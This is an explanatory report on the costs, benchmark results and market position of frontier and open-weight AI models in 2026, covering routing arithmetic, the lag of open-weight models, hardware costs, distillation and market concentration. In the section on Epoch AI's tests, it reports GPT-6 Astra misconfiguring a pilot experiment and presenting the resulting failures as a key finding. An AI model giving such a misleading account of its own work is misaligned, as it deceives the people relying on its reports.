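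Sol's results also varied by task. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its index of coding agents. The drop came mainly from a test of questions about software, where the new model left out key facts more often. A developer who chose GPT-6.2 Sol for its overall score could get a worse coding assistant than GPT-6.1 Sol.

The last few points on the index are very expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 a task. Sol scored 57 at about 94 cents a task, assuming it costs 15% of the $6.24 that GPT-6 Astra cost on the current version of the index. On that estimate, Fable scores eight points higher than Sol and costs about 28 times as much.

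Lowering the effort setting is another way to save. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 a task at low effort, less than a quarter of its cost at maximum. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis put Astra's low-effort cost at 82 cents, compared with 51 cents for Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5. At their highest settings, Astra scored 53 and Sonnet 38. A strong model that writes less can compete on price with a weaker one, but it also loses some ability.

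A cheap model can sometimes match an expensive one. In a July test of office workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 42.6% of the objectives at $0.49 a task, while GPT-5.5 completed 42.1% at $1.32. Flash also broke the fewest business rules, at 0.46 violations a task. But both models left more than half of the objectives unfinished, so the cheaper one may still not be good enough for the work. Agents did worst in finance, where they completed about half as large a share of the objectives as in customer support and operations.

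Fronset's *When Paying More for a Model Stops Buying a Better Score* uses the company's own benchmark to test models on single steps rather than whole jobs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 8.69 out of 10 at judging whether claims were consistent, at 3 cents a run, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.60 at 36 cents. Cheap models also tied with more expensive ones at translation and at tightening factual claims. The cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did worse at labelling groups of documents by topic, scoring 8.01. Sonnet scored 8.55 on that task, and Opus scored barely higher at more than twice Sonnet's price.

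Fronset treats two models as tied when the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlap. Overlap doesn't prove the models are equally good, since a larger test might show a difference. The ranges for Haiku and Sonnet on the labelling task overlap slightly too, so Fronset's evidence for a gap there is weaker than it suggests. The results still support trying the cheaper model first on work of this kind, where a test costs a few cents.

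These comparisons help explain why buyers are shopping around. In September, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported that AI companies were starting to compete on cost. Business speakers quoted in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said open-weight models and cheaper releases helped them control spending. But the cheap option is often a closed model. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (Village, 2026) found that by late October an open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of price points.

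In another comparison, from early September, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models have 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. A model that scores slightly lower than another sometimes completes only half as many jobs, so this figure does not show that mid-tier models can do 90% of a flagship's jobs.

### When a few points double the output

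The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the project as completed only if the result is at least as good. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Anthropic's later figures, given in the first section, were 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both times, Anthropic's top model completed about twice as many projects as the one below it.

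Opus 5.5 scores 59 on the Intelligence Index, close to Fable 5.2's 65. A model can therefore score close to another on a broad index and still be far behind it on finished work. One likely reason is that a long project has many chances for mistakes.

Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of its runs (0.99²⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 36%. If a run costs $6 with the stronger model and $1 with the weaker one, and a person checks every run, the weaker model costs less per success only if each check costs under about $2.90. At $30 an hour, that is just under six minutes of work.

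A builder could give 12 of the 20 steps to the weaker model, in line with Belcak and colleagues' estimate for MetaGPT. The result would depend on which 12 steps the builder chose.

| Who does the steps | Cost of a run | Runs that succeed | Cost per success, free check | Cost per success, $20 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model does all 20 | $6 | 82% | $7.34 | $31.79 |
| Weak model does all 20 | $1 | 36% | $2.79 | $58.58 |
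| Weak model does 12 at random | $3 | 50% | $6.02 | $46.13 |
| Weak model does 12 easy steps, at 99% reliability | $3 | 82% | $3.67 | $28.12 |

In this example, splitting the steps at random is never the cheapest choice. Using the weak model throughout costs less if a check costs under $2.90, and using the strong model throughout costs less if a check costs more than that. Splitting saves money when the builder can find steps on which the weak model is as reliable as the strong one. With the 12 easy steps, the mixed system is the cheapest of the four once a check costs more than about 56 cents. Most of the value of routing therefore comes from knowing where the weak model fails, which takes testing and past data.

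Checking each step as it happens helps even more. If a free test catches every error and the weak model can retry, the model needs about 21 steps instead of 20 and finishes nearly every run for about $1.05. Programmers can sometimes arrange this by running tests after each change. An agent preparing a legal argument has no such test, so if it misreads a contract at step 3, the error may go unnoticed until a lawyer reads the final draft, or later.

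The example is simplified. Real agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so the weak model may do better than the example suggests if it finds its errors, or worse if each fix introduces a new one. The example also assumes that both models can usually complete each step, which is often untrue of hard tasks.

### What the best models still miss

Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

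An earlier round in October tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results against requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every output would have needed revision or been unusable if an employee had submitted it.

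Some of the failures were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. A manager who read only the summary might have believed it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

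Even the best model can't yet do work like this alone, so a cheap model can't replace it. An expert has to correct every result, and a stronger model is worth its price if it reduces those corrections enough.

Whether a model can do a particular task can change quickly. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Cheaper models will probably reach the same standard later, but until then, only people who can pay for a frontier model can automate the task.

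### Builders without a cheap option

For most builders, a cheap model is adequate for at least part of their system, such as extracting details from emails, sorting documents or translating ordinary text. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects Opus 5.5 to be at least as good as Claude Fable 5.2 for most everyday purposes, though it costs half as much. He recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. OpenAI divides its models similarly in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

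In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the fields where frontier ability is worth the most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, trading and software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and wrote that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. The list reflects their judgement about value, so it doesn't prove that cheap models fail in those fields. But many of the fields involve long jobs, checking by expensive experts, or rivals who will exploit a mistake.

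Large companies in these fields can usually afford frontier models. Small organizations, such as a two-person security firm or a biology laboratory with a small grant, are the most likely to have no adequate cheap option. They need models as capable as those their larger rivals use, but they have less data from past jobs to train a router or fine-tune a model, and fewer staff to check the results.

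Small builders may still be able to choose a cheaper frontier model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI sells Astra, however, and Fable's score leaves out nine tasks that a backup model completed. Kan and colleagues also ranked Astra first on their own benchmark but found it poor at software engineering. A small builder can therefore save a lot by switching to a cheaper frontier model if it is good at the builder's kind of work.

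It is hardest to save money on the longest tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild software without the source code or human help. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months, and a month of work at $120 an hour costs about $19,000, so the run could be much cheaper than an engineer if it succeeded. But the best model in June solved only 56% of the test. A well-funded company can afford to try again after a failed run, while a hobbyist or a new firm may have enough money for only one attempt.

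## How far open-weight models trail, and what it takes to run them

Builders who can't afford closed frontier models, or don't want to depend on them, can use open-weight models instead, but they get each new ability later. Estimates made in 2026 put the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it at about six weeks to ten months. The estimates vary mostly because researchers use different tests and count the time differently. The longer ones are probably more accurate for difficult work. The strongest open-weight models also need hardware that few people own, so most users have to rent it.

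### Counting back from a release

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the latest measurement, from December 3. It counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open-weight model came out in the next four weeks, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on December 1 and was 175 days behind.

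The lag is therefore shortest on the day a new open-weight model appears, and it grows by a day every day until the next one. It also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

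Someone deciding whether to wait for an open-weight model needs a forecast of when one will match today's best closed model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated in July that Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Trend lines suggested that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The wait was probably shorter. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November 4, seven months after the Mythos announcement. This comparison is loose because the two writers used different scales.

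### Why eight points suggests seven months

Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on the same index for January to May 2026.

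The months and the points don't agree. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a gap of 8 points takes seven months to cross:

8 points / 14 points a year × 12 months = 6.9 months

The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which corresponds to 6 to 9.4 months of progress. Four months of progress at the same rate would produce a gap of less than 5 points. Edwards and Emberson also compare the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

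Much of the discrepancy comes from how Edwards and Emberson decide when an open-weight model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on resampled test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored when it came out in November 2025. But Kimi's range in Epoch AI's data is 148 to 159, so the two could count as level under this rule.

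When Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as caught up only if its best estimate was higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference is small and unsurprising, because closed models improve in jumps and 14 points a year is an average. Six or seven months is a better estimate than four for the first half of 2026. By September 1, after the release of Kimi K3, the gap had narrowed to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That is a little over four months of progress.

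### The lag on different kinds of work

Kimi K3 started an argument about whether the lag had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Other researchers tested open-weight models on a wider range of work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five fields, two of which used questions that the developers could not have seen. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, both measured hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings that include a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

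| Source | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's main index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | About 5 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
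| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests | About 8 months |

The first two rows describe the same model in the same week. scaling01 explains that agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI's index also includes very hard mathematics, on which Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index was preliminary, but a difference of more than three months is too large for that alone to explain.

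The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. An analysis of 17 tests, made before Kimi K3 came out, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It measured the time from when a closed model passed a score threshold to when the first open-weight model passed the same threshold. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers of open-weight models train more heavily for them or let the questions slip into their training data. Epoch AI sees the same pattern and expects its own estimate to understate the true gap. However, the longer lag on private tests may partly reflect how the models are hosted. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse.

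Open-weight models also seem to fall further behind on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but the result is consistent with the calculation in the previous section, where small differences in reliability added up over 20 steps.

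Professional work shows a similar divide. In Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On expert-graded office tasks, Kimi was 92 Elo points below Claude Fable 5, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap is wider on long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. A lawyer reviewing many contracts could therefore lose much more by switching to an open-weight model than a web designer, who could lose very little.

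### Whether the gap is closing

In June, the AI company Doubleword fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and extended it to zero. The line reached zero on the date in the title of its article, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). Raschka's figure for that date is 93 days. He used a different Artificial Analysis index, but his figure is still far from the zero that Doubleword projected.

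Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that catching up takes half as long in each era of AI. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. The halving depends on using Opus 4.5 as the starting model. GPT-5.2 did better on their tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, a drop of less than half from 8.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

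Other measurements differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. The average lag Epoch AI measured rose from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 tests found that the lag had been growing since January 2025. Because so few open-weight models are at the top, one release can reverse a trend. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay close in coding but to remain in "a state of perpetual catch-up" overall, because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

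All of these figures compare released models, and laboratories often have stronger ones that they haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the public didn't get a model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out on June 9. Amazon's Ergo reached that level a little under six months after the public release, or about nine months after the February date if the version inside Anthropic was already that good. The longer gap measures Anthropic's own lead, but the shorter one is more relevant to competition between firms that use AI, because most customers can't buy an unreleased model.

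### Memory, chips and skill

A computer has to keep all of a model's parameters in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files total 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 20 H100s, spread over three standard servers. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold them in one server. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at the same precision, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 5090, a graphics card made for computer games, with memory left over.

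Each job also needs working memory for the text the model has read so far. An agent with a 240,000-token record uses far more than a short question, so a machine that can answer many people's questions at once may be able to run only a few agents.

Large models usually activate only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces computation. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time, or 5%. The machine still has to hold all of them in memory, because the next token may require different ones. One person using such a model would leave most of that memory idle, so a host with many customers can run it far more cheaply.

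People with smaller machines have to accept weaker models. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna was only 8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that models running on a graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier is more optimistic, but it was based on question-and-answer tests and a chatbot ranking, which are much easier for small models than agent work. The card, an RTX 5090, costs about $2,500, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

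Someone also has to install the model, keep it running and fix it when it breaks. In Mozilla's survey of 1,494 developers (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*), 27% named the cost of machines or computing as an obstacle to using open models, 24% named maintenance, 23% the difficulty of deployment and 22% a lack of specialist support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones.

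Mozilla blames developers' trouble with open models on poor tools rather than small budgets. Larger companies got closed models into products more often than small companies did, but not open ones. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operations than those who stayed, but no more about cost. This is reasonable evidence about people who had tried open models, but it can't show how many never tried because they couldn't afford the machines. Cost was also still the most common complaint overall.

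### Renting from a host or owning the machines

Owning makes sense only with enough steady work. The number of jobs at which the two options cost the same is

break-even jobs per day = yearly cost of owning / (365 × rental price per job)

Suppose the machines to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $500,000 and last four years, power and space cost $50,000 a year, and an engineer at $120 an hour spends 500 hours a year maintaining them. The total is $235,000 a year. These figures are invented, except for the engineer's rate, which Ord used. Renting the model costs $6 for each example job from the first section.

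| Jobs a day | Cost per job, renting | Cost per job, owning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.00 | $64.38 |
| 107 | $6.00 | $6.02 |
| 500 | $6.00 | $1.29 |

A firm with ten jobs a day would pay more than ten times the rental price per job to own the machines, and more than twice the $24 that Claude Fable 5.2 costs. A firm with 500 jobs a day would pay about a fifth of the rental price per job, if the machines could keep up. Discounts for stored text would lower the rental price, so a firm would need more jobs a day to break even on owning. Demand also has to be steady, because a firm that needs all its capacity for only two hours a day still pays for the machines during the other 22.

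The payments firm Stripe has that kind of demand. It moved 50 million requests a day from closed models to open ones on its own machines and cut its costs by 73%, according to nocode.tech's *Mozilla just published the definitive report on open source AI*. The account is second-hand, but owning the machines should save money at an average of almost 600 requests a second, a volume that a two-person start-up is very unlikely to reach.

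For an individual, buying a card to save money makes even less sense. An RTX 5090 cost $2,500, which would pay for more than 8,000 of the example jobs on GPT-6 Luna, or one a day for almost 23 years. People who buy one usually need other reasons, and AISI lists some: the data never go back to the model's developer, the user can adapt the model, and no company can change or withdraw it.

Renters of open-weight models keep some of this protection because they can change hosts. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output price on August 16 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level, which gave its customers reason to consider switching to another host.

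How much renting an open-weight model saves depends on which model it replaces. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, before its August price increase. In another, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The saving nearly disappears against a cheap closed model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

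A shortage of memory chips made owning hardware harder in 2026. AI data centres need enormous amounts of memory, and the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders have tied up about half of the available capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. It also expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

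Hosts need memory too, but they can spread its cost over many customers, while someone buying a computer pays the whole increase at once. The fall in cheap phones hurts the poorest users more, because they will find it harder to buy the phones that the World Bank's "Small AI" depends on. Demand for large models in rich countries is therefore raising the price of the main alternative to those models.

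### Whether the supply will last

Open-weight models are a useful substitute only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Many of the companies that publish them have far less computing power than their closed rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

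A company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can try to invent better methods, copy theirs, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that invention favours the smaller company, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computation and the richest laboratories can outbid everyone for researchers. Copying helps, but leaders can copy too, and a closed laboratory can read everything an open one publishes. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most, because leaders have no stronger model to train on.

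Distillation is also cheap. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens of text to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even if all 100 billion were output tokens, they would cost $4 million at Claude Fable 5.2's current price of $40 per million. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broad ability with several times less computation, which would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computation but not eliminate it.

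The R1 experiments also show the limits of distillation. The original model scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, one with 7 billion scored 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On a set of mathematics problems, the smallest model still scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for the original. Distillation therefore transfers a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, which may help explain why open-weight models do well on some tests and badly on others. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder's article on a joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, suggests this explanation for the model's uneven results. CAISI's overall estimate of those skills is based on a single test of 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error.

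Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese companies' work called it one factor among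 several.

How much open-weight models depend on distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, matters to anyone who relies on them. If distillation is the main reason they keep up, American companies could lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts or selling their best models only to selected customers. If it is one of several reasons, such measures would slow open-weight developers only a little. Epoch AI's reasoning supports the second view, because a model also learns to reason by trial and error, and a company has to do that training itself.

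Developers may also stop publishing open-weight models. Alibaba has released many, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed releases. Other companies have become more open. Baidu, a Chinese search company, gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, and Amazon published Ergo in December. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it.

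If developers stopped releasing open weights, users could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the newest closed ones. A three-month lag would grow to 15 months after a year. That would hardly matter for sorting repair tickets, but it would put a small firm at a greater disadvantage against rivals that use the newest closed models.

### Share of tokens and share of spending

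The most often quoted figure for the use of open-weight models comes from a report by the bank Citi, which puts their share of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter at 34% in January 2026 and 65% in June. The Citi report is cited secondhand in 葉 (2026), *AI運算成本暴增 企業加速轉用平價模型尋求解方*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on USA Today.

*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) adds up OpenRouter's daily token counts for the ten largest developers. Closed models had 60% of the tokens in March, but open models had 60% by the middle of June. That month, the Financial Times found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026). By August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, and Chinese companies had built seven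 of those eight.

However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them easily, and such people are unusually likely to try a cheap one. A bank with an Anthropic contract, or someone with a ChatGPT subscription, doesn't appear in the data. Epoch AI calls the OpenRouter figures misleading for this reason.

OpenRouter is also a small marketplace. The ten developers' models processed about 6 trillion tokens a day there in June. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenRouter's figures also miss a lot of open-weight use, including everything that firms like Stripe run on their own machines. They are good evidence that price-conscious developers moved to open-weight models in 2026, but not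 that two thirds of all AI use moved to them.

Open-weight models' share of spending must be much lower than their share of tokens. According to 葉, Citi puts the price of Chinese models at as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with an average of $4 for the best models. If open-weight models had 65% of OpenRouter's tokens at 18 cents and closed models had the rest at $4, open-weight models would account for about 8% of spending. If open-weight models cost $1 on average, they would account for 32%. Both estimates are rough because some closed models are also very cheap.

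Company revenues support the same conclusion. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized sales at more than $65 billion. Fireworks would take in less than $15 billion a year even if it charged $1 per million tokens, and it probably charges less.

Low spending on open-weight models can understate their importance, because a user who switches to one might pay 18 cents instead of $4. But the figures also show that many customers still pay a high price for closed models when a cheaper one is a few months behind. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both.

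## Whether a few suppliers can set prices or refuse access

Customers who keep paying for closed models depend on the seller for a reasonable price and continued access. Competition has protected them fairly well on price so far, but less well on access, because sellers and governments have sometimes withheld a model from customers willing to pay for it.

### Why the market could end up with few sellers

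*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares the makers of language models with the online platforms of the early 2000s. The platform markets also began with many competitors that lost money for years. Most eventually gave up, and the few survivors could charge far more than their costs.

The main reason to expect the same of AI is its cost structure. A developer pays a large sum to train a model, a smaller one to adapt it to a field such as health care, and very little for each answer after that. The computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. A year later, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, probably close to the cost of producing them. These costs favour the seller with the most customers, which can also sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and travel agents.

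If training costs double while the market stays the same size, it can support only about half as many developers. But the AI market has grown very fast, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Users' conversations give a developer data for improving its model, and a better model attracts more users. This cycle matters less than it did for online platforms, because such data aren't the main source of improvement, and extra data can help a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. People also tend to stay with a service they know. But unlike a social network, ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to one person when another joins, so one of the strongest causes of monopoly is mostly missing.

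A laboratory may also be able to use its strongest internal model to write code and run research, and so finish the next model sooner. If progress doesn't get much harder, the leader pulls further ahead with each model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up the company's own research. A company selling shares has legal reasons to stress its risks, but this risk is close to what Korinek and Vipra feared.

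Ties to cloud companies also raised concerns. By September 2024, Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive supplier of computing while developing competing models, so it could have forced OpenAI out of the market. But common ownership can also lower prices by replacing several markups with one. If a chip maker, a cloud company and a model company each add 50%, a product that costs $1 to make sells for $3.38, compared with $1.50 if a single owner adds 50% once.

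Despite these pressures, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as the clear leader. A year later, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and by November 2024 they counted 16. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit.

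### What costlier inference changes

Their analysis assumes that answers are cheap to produce. Models now reason at length and agents run for hours, and Ord argued that higher running costs would leave more room for smaller companies. Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, show how far running costs have risen at one leading developer.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. He puts its spending on computing for research and future models at $9.7 billion, about four times as much.

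The research figure is probably too high for computing alone. The investor research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves only $8.9 billion for the first half. If $2.4 billion of that went on serving customers, the $6.5 billion left for everything else is still nearly three times as much.

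Anthropic therefore doesn't yet resemble Ord's hammer maker, which spends most of its money on production. Most of Anthropic's computing costs don't depend directly on how many customers it has, so size remains a large advantage, much as Korinek and Vipra described.

### Many developers, few at the top

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that 47 developers had language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Over the same 27 months, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%, or by about half each year, somewhat faster than Zhu's estimate of 40%.

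We can learn little about the top tier from these counts, because there are almost ten models for each developer and many of them are small or cheap. The OECD also found that the number of developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years. But a model is on this frontier if it is the cheapest at its level of quality, so a developer can get there with a weak model. More suppliers of weak models wouldn't do much to lower the prices of the strongest ones.

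Someone who needs the very best model has far less choice. Anthropic and OpenAI make the two models that lead Artificial Analysis's index, and the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few sellers dominate it. But it also found that models stay on the OECD's frontier for only a few months. Two sellers that keep overtaking each other can hold prices down, as long as they continue to compete.

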